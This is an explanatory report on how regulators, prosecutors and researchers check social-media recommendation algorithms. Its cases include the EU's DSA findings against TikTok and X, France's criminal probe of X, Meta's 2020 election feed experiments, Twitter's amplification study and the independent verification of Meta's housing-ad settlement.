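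## Regulators and prosecutors who demand the algorithm

Public authorities can demand a platform's data, whereas vetted researchers need approval to get it. The European Commission enforces the DSA against very large platforms and can fine those that withhold evidence. In November 2026 it accused TikTok of recommending long runs of harmful videos, basing its case on internal documents, data and tests without needing the exact algorithm. French prosecutors demanded X's algorithm in July 2025. X refused, and the prosecutors have since asked judges to put Elon Musk under formal investigation, on accusations that go well beyond the algorithm.

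### What the European Commission can demand

The Commission's powers come from several articles of the DSA:

- It can require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender (Article 40).
- It can demand documents and other information (Article 67).
- It can inspect the company's premises and require explanations of its IT systems and algorithms there (Article 69).
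- It can order access to databases and algorithms, and appoint outside experts to help it (Article 72).

Freshfields considers the access powers intentionally broad. They could cover the data used to train and assess a recommender as well as its technical documentation. The power to demand explanations matters because such documentation is often hard to understand on its own. The Commission may request only what it needs to check compliance with the DSA. It can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover for giving misleading answers or refusing an inspection.

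Commission officials have a duty of professional secrecy and may use what they collect only to enforce the DSA. A company under investigation can see the Commission's file, on terms that protect others' business secrets. The public sees much less. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) noted in March that the Commission had yet to publish a redacted version of the findings against TikTok it had announced a month earlier. The Commission also can't fully control who sees a decision once the company has a copy. For example, members of the US Congress released its X decision.

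The Commission gets technical help from its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in Seville in April 2023. The centre's staff, who include data scientists and social scientists, analyse platforms' risk assessments, test their algorithms and assist with inspections.

### The demand for X's documents

The Commission has been investigating X under the DSA since December 2023. On 17 January 2025 it told X to submit internal documentation on its recommender, including recent changes, by 15 February. It also ordered X to preserve documents about any changes to the recommender during the rest of the year, and requested access to some of X's commercial programming interfaces so that its staff could examine content moderation and how posts went viral.

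X rebuilt its feed during 2025, and an investigator who saw only the new version could not tell what the old one had done in January. Publishing code does not solve this problem, but the order to preserve documents addresses it, because records of each change could show what engineers altered, when and on whose instructions.

In January 2026 the Commission extended the investigation to how X had assessed the risks of its recommender, including its switch to a system based on Grok. The Commission had fined X the month before, but over other matters.

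### TikTok's "addictive design"

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission reached preliminary findings against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it.

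The Commission based these findings on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to requests for information, as well as published research and interviews with experts. The list includes neither source code nor tests of the live service. The accusation didn't require them, because anyone with TikTok's risk assessment and its data on night-time use can check whether the assessment took the data into account.

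TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that the company pointed to its safeguards for users aged 13 to 17. TikTok sets a default daily limit of 60 minutes on their accounts and interrupts their feeds after 10pm with a guided meditation. The Commission thinks people can dismiss TikTok's time-management tools too easily. TikTok's logs should show how many teenagers keep scrolling after each prompt, which could settle much of this disagreement.

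In July the Commission also made preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram. AFP's *EU tells Meta to change Facebook, Instagram's 'addictive design'* (2026) reported that the Commission accused Meta of failing to limit the risks, especially to children and vulnerable adults, of features designed to keep people on the platforms.

### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The findings of 6 November 2026 concern the recommender more directly. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials told journalists they had deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules.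 Hundreds of videos about what someone eats in a day might be harmful even if a single one is not.

The Commission says that TikTok did not adequately assess the risk and that its safeguards do not work. These accusations need different evidence.

TikTok's own risk report supports the accusation about assessment. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that TikTok had recognised the danger of "Concentrated Content" but had rated it only as part of a broad category that also included dangerous challenges and spending too long on the app. TikTok rated that category's risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

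TikTok supported the lower rating partly with figures on the videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against repetition, dispersion, applies to videos that TikTok allows and is meant to stop the feed from showing many similar ones in a row. Isola points out that removal figures can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also did not state how much repetition it tolerates.

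The Commission needed tests or logs to support the accusation that the safeguards don't work, because it concerns their effects. The table lists the Commission's objections and how an investigator could check each one.

| TikTok's safeguard | The Commission's objection | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | Similar videos still appear too often | Compare users with dispersion to a control group without it |
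| Refreshing the feed | It helps only briefly | Refresh the feeds of test accounts and record them for several weeks |
| "Not interested" button | It stops working after a while, because viewing time counts for more | Press the button on two sets of accounts, but let only one set linger on similar videos |

TikTok has at least once had the kind of control group required for the first check. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on TikTok's internal review of the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review found that he had been in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing this group with the other 90% could show how much those changes reduced repetition. The Commission can demand such results, but an outsider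 would have no way to know that the experiment existed.

### A case without the exact algorithm

The Commission obtained TikTok's internal documents and data. Its officials also analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official told journalists that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

This makes sense for a claim about what TikTok recommends. If accounts that linger on sad videos keep receiving more of them after pressing "not interested", investigators have observed the problem directly. But the 20,000 videos are hard to evaluate without knowing how many accounts they came from.

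The exact algorithm could still become relevant. According to the Commission's press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), TikTok's algorithm "prioritises" viewing time over users' choice to see less of something. Test accounts can show that the button for seeing less fails, but it might fail for another reason, such as only blocking videos from one creator. TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted its platform's architecture. If the two sides keep arguing about the architecture, they will need to look at the ranking weights, the models' inputs or documents that explain them.

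Officials said they had spent two and a half years building their investigative tools and kept their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game the tests. That is a sound precaution, but TikTok has a right to examine the file and reply, and it can't properly challenge a test if it doesn't know how investigators ran it. The Commission could disclose how it set up the accounts behind these findings while keeping secret the accounts it plans to use next.

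The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal and test the algorithm regularly. An outsider could partly check whether TikTok had stopped using viewing time by comparing two sets of accounts that click on the same things, only one of which lingers on sad videos. An investigator would still need inside access to confirm that no model receives viewing time in some other form.

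TikTok can reply in writing before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Officials believe the case is the first enforcement action of its kind anywhere. They said it had directly inspired part of a proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, that would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement to choose what children see.

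### The French criminal investigation of X

On 12 January 2025 French prosecutors received two reports alleging that X's algorithm was being used for foreign interference, one from a member of parliament and the other from a senior official at a public institution. The Parquet de Paris (2025), the city's public prosecutor's office, made its own checks and took contributions from French researchers and public bodies. On 9 July it asked the gendarmerie, a national police force, to investigate X on suspicion of tampering with the operation of a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one, both as an organised group.

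These offences fit hackers more naturally than a company that changes its own software. The judges will have to decide whether X could commit the tampering offence by altering its own recommender.

On 19 July the prosecutors sent X a formal request for its algorithm, and X refused. X said they also wanted "real-time data", but the prosecutors said they had asked only for the algorithm. According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, *X says it won’t cooperate with ‘politically motivated’ French probe*, X denied the allegations and claimed a legal right to refuse. It argued that the investigation distorted French law for political ends and threatened free speech, and that the experts who would analyse the data were hostile to X. Capital Brief reported that X also complained of not knowing the specific allegations against it.

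Trade secrecy is not among the reasons given in these reports. The prosecutors had offered X a secure channel and confidential access for investigators, which would have addressed much of that objection.

The investigation then grew to cover more than the algorithm. On 3 February 2026 police searched X's French offices, with officers from the EU police agency Europol present. The Parquet de Paris (2026) said it had widened the case after reports that Grok had produced Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. It was also investigating suspected complicity in the possession and distribution of child sexual abuse images. An office search can turn up internal messages and documents, but X's live code and models are probably on servers elsewhere.

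The prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. Musk did not attend, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026).

In May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers. The Parquet de Paris (2026) listed nine groups of suspected offences, which still included tampering with the operation of a data-processing system. It asked the judges to put Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings, under formal investigation. In French law this step requires serious or consistent evidence but is not a finding of guilt. If the suspects don't respond to a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as putting them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation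 into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

The request appears to have still been pending in late August. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reported then that Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was calling in a book due out in September for Musk to be formally investigated.

Even a complete copy of the algorithm might not show whether foreign interference took place, because a rule in the code does not reveal who asked for it. Investigators would need records of changes to the recommender, staff messages about those changes, and the version that was running at the time of the alleged interference. X has rebuilt the system since then, and the code and weights it published in August 2026 are from the rebuilt version.

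### X's objection to the experts

X said the prosecutors wanted two researchers, David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi, to analyse its data. Chavalarias, a mathematician, directs the Paris Complex Systems Institute, and Panahi leads the institute's AI platform. X accused both of "open hostility" and said Chavalarias ran the "Escape X" campaign, which encourages people to leave X. Panahi told Reuters that he had no role in the investigation, and that his name had come up by mistake because he had worked with Chavalarias before. X stood by its statement. Chavalarias did not respond to Reuters.

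The objection to Chavalarias has some merit. The campaign appears to be HelloQuitteX, which a government minister defended in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of France's parliament, as a participatory science project run by Chavalarias's institute. That may be accurate, but the people running a scientific project can still take a side on whether others should use X. Chavalarias has also written a book, *Toxic Data*. Schuh, reviewing it in *Les réseaux sociaux, incompatibles avec la démocratie ?*, says it concludes that networks such as X are dangerous for democracy.

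His analysis could still be right. His criticism of X comes partly from studying it, since the book grew out of a project that analysed political activity on Twitter. People who know a platform well enough to audit it have often formed opinions about it, so excluding every critic would rule out much of the available expertise. But an auditor's opinions matter more when the evidence is secret, because other researchers can't repeat the work.

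If the company chose who inspects its algorithm, the inspector might favor the company, which is a weakness of the DSA's annual audits. US courts handle source code better, because each side can object to the other's experts and a judge decides.

Parties to a French criminal case can ask the investigating judge to add an expert of their choice from an official list. The judge could appoint someone with no public position on X, and X could ask for a second expert to examine the same material. If both experts recorded every query they ran, a third person could check any result they disagreed on.

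X had good reason to ask for different experts, but replacing them would have resolved its objection, so the objection was a poor reason to withhold the algorithm entirely. The head of the section that ran the investigation has also published a book about her battle with Musk while the case is open, which makes it easier for X to argue that the case is personal. This makes it more important that someone other than the prosecutors chooses the experts.

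### Watching the system run in Britain

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, can require a company to give it remote access to watch the service's algorithms work in real time, which could avoid some of the trouble of handing over code. Ofcom can also require tests or demonstrations and view the results.

This could let Ofcom see how a feed scores videos, which an ordinary sock-puppet account can't show. To check whether a feed pushes self-harm videos at 14-year-olds, for example, Ofcom could ask the company to score one such video for a test account registered to a 14-year-old, make the account linger on several similar videos, and score the original again. If the score rose sharply, Ofcom would have seen how the feed responds to a single change in behaviour without taking a copy of the model.

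Ofcom would still need to confirm that a demonstration matched the live service, for instance by comparing the results with logs from real accounts, which it can also demand. It can enter a company's premises to carry out an audit or, at the company's expense, appoint an outside expert, called a "skilled person", to report on a particular problem. British law restricts what Ofcom may publish about a business without its consent, so the public might learn Ofcom's conclusion but not see the scores.

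Much of Ofcom's early enforcement under the Online Safety Act concerned simpler matters, such as age checks on pornography sites. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an online message board, £20,000 for ignoring requests for information. These were ordinary requests for documents, so the case did not show how well Ofcom could examine a recommendation algorithm by watching it run.

### China's register of algorithms

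China requires companies to report on their recommenders even when they are not under investigation. Since March 2022, any service whose recommendations could influence public opinion or mobilise people has had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. In August 2022 the regulator published its first list of registered algorithms. The list had 30 entries, including the algorithm behind Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

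Members of the public can look up an algorithm's name, the company behind it, its type and a short description of how it works. The company must also file an assessment of the algorithm's security risks, which the public does not see. Officials can inspect the service and require technical help and data from the company, but they must keep trade secrets confidential.

Regular filings give the authorities a record of which systems exist before anything goes wrong. The EU has to reconstruct some of that record during an investigation, as its demand for X's documents shows. But companies describe their own systems in these filings, so the regulator still has to inspect the service to check that the description is true.

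The state also checks for different things. The Chinese rules protect users, including by giving them a right to turn off personalised recommendations, but they also tell companies to promote "mainstream" values. A recommender could satisfy the regulator by suppressing lawful criticism of the government, and outsiders could not discover this from the public register.

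## Research by agreement with the company: Meta's 2020 election studies and others

A regulator can demand the results of experiments that a platform has already run. Researchers who want to run a new one usually need the company's help, because only the company can change the feed on every device a person uses, including in phone apps, which browser extensions don't reach.

The largest collaboration of this kind is the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study. Meta's researchers and a team of academics altered the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting Americans around the presidential election. The changes had large effects on what people saw but almost none on their political attitudes. In 2024 other researchers objected that Meta had also changed its ordinary ranking during the experiments, so the results might not reflect how Facebook works in normal times.

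### Who controlled the 2020 studies

Meta's researchers approached Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who chose 15 more academics. Meta had no veto over their choices. The division of work appears in the supplement to the paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, and in the team's 2023 press release, which Scimex reproduced in *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*.

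| | Academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions | Proposed and selected them | Could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds |
| Raw data on individual users | No access | Full access |
| Analysis | Reviewed the code and sometimes wrote it; watched results by screen sharing; repeated analyses on de-identified data where possible | Wrote the code that extracted the data and ran most of the first analyses |
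| Papers | Wrote them and had the final say | Commented; could request changes only to protect confidential or personal information |
| Money | Took none from Meta; foundations and universities paid for research assistants and teaching cover | Paid for recruitment, data collection and participants' fees |

NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned the participants about their politics.

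The academics also preregistered each paper. Before they had the data, they filed a plan in a public registry that stated what they would measure and how they would analyse it. The plan stayed sealed while the study ran. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to search the data for a convenient result or drop an inconvenient one, because readers can compare the paper with the plan.

The team had planned to report how many minutes a day people spent on Facebook and Instagram. Meta considered this "sensitive business information" and released only each person's use relative to the average. This had little effect on the experiments, since researchers can still see a 20% fall in use without knowing the minutes.

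Allcott and colleagues discovered that they had attached the wrong advertising data to their Instagram participants, but they had already cut the links between participants and their accounts to protect privacy. They could recover the right data for only 13% of participants. The error made part of their description of which ads people saw unreliable, but did not affect their estimates of the ads' effects.

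### Three changes to the feed

The main feed experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Meta recruited people through invitations at the top of their feeds. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that 14.6 million Facebook users saw the invitation and 193,880, or 1.3%, agreed to take part. The researchers then randomly assigned these participants to different feeds or to a control group that kept the ordinary one.

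The table shows effects on Facebook relative to the control group. The changes in time spent are calculated from figures in the team's release. For example, the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average US user, and the chronological group spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut time spent by about 21%.

| | Chronological order | No reshares | Fewer like-minded sources |
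|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Newest posts came first | Posts that someone had reshared disappeared | Posts from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's politics moved down |
| Participants | About 23,400 | About 23,400 | 23,377 |
| Political content | Up 15% | Down nearly 20% | Down slightly |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | Up 69% | Down 31% | Down 28% |
| Time on Facebook | Down about 21% | Down about 5% | No significant change |
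| Polarisation | No significant change | No significant change | No measurable change |

The chronological experiment also included about 21,000 Instagram users, and its results for attitudes were similar. People who saw no reshares knew less about the news afterwards, probably because they had been getting much of their political news from reshares.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the third experiment. Meta's software estimated each person's political leaning and that of their friends, groups and pages. Moving like-minded sources down cut their share of the feed from 53.7% to 36.2%. Sources from the other side made up only part of the difference, rising from 20.7% to 27.9%. Participants became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

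The study found no detectable change in any of its eight main measures of attitude, including affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each measure. An effect of that size is about as large as the shift in policy views that Gauthier and colleagues later found when they turned X's algorithm on for people who had been without it.

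But the Meta experiments only removed or reduced parts of participants' feeds. The team avoided increasing anyone's exposure to like-minded content for ethical reasons, and Nyhan and colleagues accept that an increase might raise polarisation more than a decrease lowers it. Gauthier and colleagues' results on X suggest that experiments that switch an algorithm off can also miss effects it has already had. Participants' friends kept their ordinary feeds and went on sharing what they saw there. The experiments therefore measure the effects of changing one person's feed for three months, and provide little evidence about the effects of changing everyone's for years.

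Other experiments in the project produced similar results. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) covers 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, some of whom saw no political ads for six weeks before the election. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge or polarisation.

### "Independence by permission"

The project had an official observer, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison whom Meta did not pay. He spent more than 500 hours in meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He concluded in *Science* that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for others because the academics had "independence by permission". He explained his reasons to Hendrix (2023) in the interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

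Meta paid for the research and kept the raw data. It also limited the questions more than the formal rules suggest. Some academics wanted to invent new versions of the feed and test whether they reduced polarisation, but Meta allowed them only to remove or reorder what Facebook already offered. The project covered one election in one country. Most of the academics had earlier connections with Facebook's data-sharing work, so a critic could regard them as already vetted by Meta.

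Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer what they knew. This matters because outsiders can't request data if they don't know it is available. In one episode that fits this account, the academics on one paper asked for data on who was connected to whom, and understood that Meta had refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher told them that using network data would have been possible, and that another paper in the project was using some. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta's staff had held back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

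The order of publication also affected press coverage. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner they expected these papers to show the smallest effects. Starting with them made practical sense, because experiments are quicker to analyse than the spread of information across all of Facebook. But it meant that the first headlines were mostly favourable to Meta.

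According to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote that the experiments added to research showing little evidence that Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought Clegg went beyond the findings and was answering a claim that no serious researcher was making. Stroud and Tucker summarised the results more carefully, saying that changing the algorithm for a few months is unlikely to change people's attitudes and that they did not know why.

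Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". They had that independence when interpreting the results, but they could not independently inspect the raw data, and Meta decided which kinds of experiment they could run.

### The feed that changed during the experiment

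The academics had committed to a plan, but Meta had not committed to keep its ranking unchanged. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election, which made news from untrustworthy sources less visible. These changes altered the control group's feed, and the paper on the chronological experiment, led by Andrew Guess of Princeton, did not report them.

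Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect from a separate Facebook dataset that counts how often people viewed links to news sites. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sites' share of those views was about 24% lower than during the rest of the year they examined. They got similar results with a different set of site ratings.

Random assignment still made the two groups comparable, and both lived through the same election, so the difference between them is a fair estimate of how a chronological feed compared with the feed Facebook was running that autumn. The estimate may be wrong for Facebook's usual algorithm, which most readers wanted to know about.

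A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Untrustworthy sources made up 2.6% of the control group's feeds and 69% more, or about 4.4%, of the chronological feeds. Suppose the emergency changes cut the control group's figure by 24% throughout the experiment and left the chronological feeds alone. The usual algorithm would then have shown:

2.6% ÷ 0.76 ≈ 3.4%

The chronological figure would be about 28% higher than that, not 69%. If the cut applied only from 3 November, it would have covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and the chronological figure would be about 46% higher. In either case, the algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by a much smaller margin.

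These numbers can't be exact, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also compared one period with another, so events other than the ranking changes may have affected their estimate. They note that a surge of election misinformation could have hidden part of the drop.

It is harder to judge how this affects the findings on polarisation. If Facebook's usual feed polarises people and the emergency version did so less, the experiment would have underestimated the benefit of leaving the algorithmic feed. The other two feed experiments can't settle this, because all three used the same control group. The project's deactivation experiment provides better evidence. People left Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election, mostly before the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured. Leaving barely changed their attitudes either, though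 six weeks is a short time.

*Science* published the criticism in September 2024 with a reply from the original team. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that results might differ under another ranking system, but that general warning did not mention that the system had changed during the experiment. Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much, according to Courthouse News. The journal said in an accompanying editorial that the emergency measures might have affected the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta had been citing the paper in its defence.

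Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could change its algorithm to look better while researchers were studying it. They do not show that Meta did this, and the election gave the company another obvious reason to make changes. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. It would be easy to close this gap in future studies if the company agreed, before the experiment starts, to supply a dated log of major ranking changes.

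### Rare exposure, measured across a whole country

Company access is most useful when harm falls on a few people, because an outside auditor with 120 accounts can easily miss them all. For *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) could look at every active adult account in the United States, including 231 million on Facebook.

UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), an analysis by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, reports that content from pages, groups and websites that repeatedly posted misinformation made up 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw. But 23% of users received nearly 80% of that content. For the most exposed 2.5%, such sources supplied about 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups. Researchers could not have measured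 this concentration as precisely with an outside sample.

The team also ran an experiment on nearly 16,000 people. For three months, Meta removed most posts by these sources from the feeds of half the participants. Exposure fell by about 70%, and none of the measured beliefs or attitudes changed detectably, even among people who had seen the most such posts. On Facebook this meant removing about three out of 250 posts a day, so a large effect on the average user would have been surprising. The estimates for people who had seen the most are less precise.

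All of these figures depend on Meta's definition of an untrustworthy source as one that its fact-checking partners had flagged at least twice. Rizoiu objects that anything they missed counted as trustworthy. He cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about Covid vaccines had 46 times the total impact of those fact-checkers flagged. The estimate covers only one subject, but it is large enough to make "exposure was rare" a risky summary. An auditor could test the definition by having independent reviewers check a random sample of unflagged posts.

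### Twitter's study of its own algorithm

Starting in 2016, Twitter kept a random control group of accounts off its ranked timeline for its own purposes. By 2020 the group included nearly two million daily active accounts. Twitter's researchers, working with academics, used it to measure how much the algorithm amplified tweets by elected politicians in seven countries.

The researchers compared a party's reach among people with the ranked timeline to its reach in the control group, adjusting for group size. An amplification of 0% meant equal reach, and 100% meant double the reach. The algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in every country studied except Germany. In the United States, it also favoured right-leaning news sources. The researchers found no evidence that it amplified the far left or far right more than moderates.

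This design avoids some of the problems of Meta's studies. Nobody had to volunteer, so the results don't depend on who chooses to join a research project, and the groups had been separated for four years instead of three months. Control users still saw tweets that others had found through the algorithm, which would tend to reduce the difference between the groups. The study measured the tweets' reach but not their effect on people's opinions.

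Twitter published the result even though it was awkward for the company, which makes deliberate distortion less likely. Finding the cause would have required further experiments inside the company, but Twitter dismissed most of the team that worked on such questions after Elon Musk bought it in 2022.

### Social Science One

The academics Gary King and Nathaniel Persily set up Social Science One in 2018 to give researchers Facebook data without letting Facebook approve their findings. Its main product was a dataset of links shared on Facebook, with counts of how many users had viewed, clicked and shared each one. Facebook took until February 2020 to deliver the full version, and added random noise to the counts so that nobody could identify individual users.

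In 2021 it emerged that the data left out about half of Facebook's US users. Facebook had told researchers that the data covered everyone, but it included only people who had interacted with enough political pages for the company to estimate their leaning. People who avoid politics probably see different links from people who follow it closely, so the omission could distort almost any comparison of what Americans read. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

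Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed the problem when he compared the dataset with a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed posts and found that the numbers did not match. Users had worked with the dataset for more than a year, and nothing in it would have revealed the missing half. Checking against a second source exposed the error, as it does in the research on manipulated audits, but only because Facebook happened to publish one.

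The dataset was still valuable. Bagchi and colleagues used it to challenge the 2020 study, under an agreement with Meta that gave the company no say over their work. They report that Facebook has not updated it since 2022, so nobody could use it to repeat their check for the 2024 election.

### What came after 2020

Meta did not arrange a similar partnership for that election, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*. Papers from the 2020 project were still appearing in July 2026, more than five years after the experiments ended. Other researchers can apply to analyse the project's de-identified data in a secure online environment, according to ICPSR's *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available*. This access lets them check the published calculations and study new questions with the existing data, but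 not test the current feed.

Researchers could no longer run one of the experiments in its original form, because Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025 and so has no up-to-date list of repeat offenders there to remove from users' feeds.

In January 2024 Meta announced a smaller pilot with the Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit, to share Instagram data with researchers who study young people's well-being. The pilot offered data on how participants used Instagram but no experiments that changed their feeds.

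The EU's right of access for vetted researchers does not replace this kind of collaboration, because it does not oblige a platform to run a new experiment. A researcher who wants to test how a different ranking would affect Facebook's users on both phones and computers still needs Meta's agreement.

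## Checking a claim without handing over the code

A company can let outsiders check a particular claim without showing them its code or its users' records. Meta did this under a US legal settlement about housing advertisements. It agreed with the government on a measure of unfairness, and an outside firm checked the figures. LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion ran researchers' programs on their own records and sent back only the results. Cryptographers have developed ways for a company to prove that it computed a result with a particular model without revealing the model.

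A correct calculation can still mislead if the company supplied false inputs, the agreed measure misses the harm, or the live service uses a different model from the one tested.

### The measure in Meta's housing settlement

In June 2022 the US government accused Meta of breaching the Fair Housing Act by using algorithms that relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to decide who saw housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act at the time, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System to make ad delivery more even.

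The case concerned ads, but the system that delivers them is a close relative of the one that ranks posts. Whenever Meta has room for an ad on someone's screen, it holds an auction and calculates the value of each competing ad:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is an estimate of how likely the person is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. It has the same role as the predicted reactions in a feed's score. An advertiser can therefore target men and women equally and still reach mostly men if Meta's models predict that men are more likely to click.

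The settlement compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the part of it that saw this ad. For each audience, Meta works out what share of impressions went to each sex and to each of four racial groups. An impression is one appearance of an ad on a screen, and the eligible audience's shares come from all the ads those people saw in the 30 days. The settlement calls the gap between the audiences "variance", though it isn't the variance of statistics textbooks:

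variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − actual share|

Suppose women receive 40% of the eligible audience's impressions but 50% of the ad's. The men's shares are then 60% and 50%, and the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the ad's impressions from women to men to bring the variance to zero.

The settlement requires a set percentage of housing ads to have a variance of at most 10%, and a lower percentage to have a variance of at most 5%. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same. The table shows the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, and the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

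| Gap measured | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 onwards | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met a slightly lower set of targets for ads with at least 300 impressions.

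### What the reviewer could check

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was the settlement's outside reviewer. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse a table with one row per ad, giving the number of impressions for each group in both audiences. Guidehouse recalculated the variances and percentages, and its results for 2024 matched Meta's exactly. The match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the underlying counts, which Meta supplied.

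Guidehouse also tested how Meta produced the counts. Meta doesn't store users' race. It estimates race from surnames and postal areas, and adds random noise to protect privacy. Guidehouse invented 10,000 housing ads and 10 million users, each with a surname and a postal area. Meta ran this data through its sampling and race estimation, and Guidehouse compared the output with its own calculations. Meta's sampling showed no bias. The results depended on how probable a racial group had to be before Meta assigned a user to it, but Guidehouse accepted Meta's 50% threshold as standard practice.

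In the real data, Meta had sampled too few users for some ads, or the impressions counted by sex and by race differed by 20% or more. Guidehouse recalculated the results as if every such ad had failed. The largest drop was from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the 80.1% target. This is a good way to handle imperfect data because it shows that the faults were too small to change the outcome.

None of this would have exposed false counts. Guidehouse had no records of individual users or impressions for the period, and it ran no ads of its own. It did have some legal backing. Meta had to supply any information needed to verify compliance, and the Justice Department announced in January 2023 that the court would settle disputes about what that included.

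### An outside test of the same system

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the Variance Reduction System without help from Meta. They bought pairs of identical ads and labelled one of each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on. Advertisers must label real housing ads, so the team used ads for other things, including a hair product, golf and two universities. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20, and each pair went to two separate audiences with the same mix of race and sex, drawn from North Carolina's voter records.

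The team ran 36 pairs, 18 to measure race and 18 to measure sex. In all 18 race pairs, the racial gap was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The gap between the sexes was mostly small even without the system.

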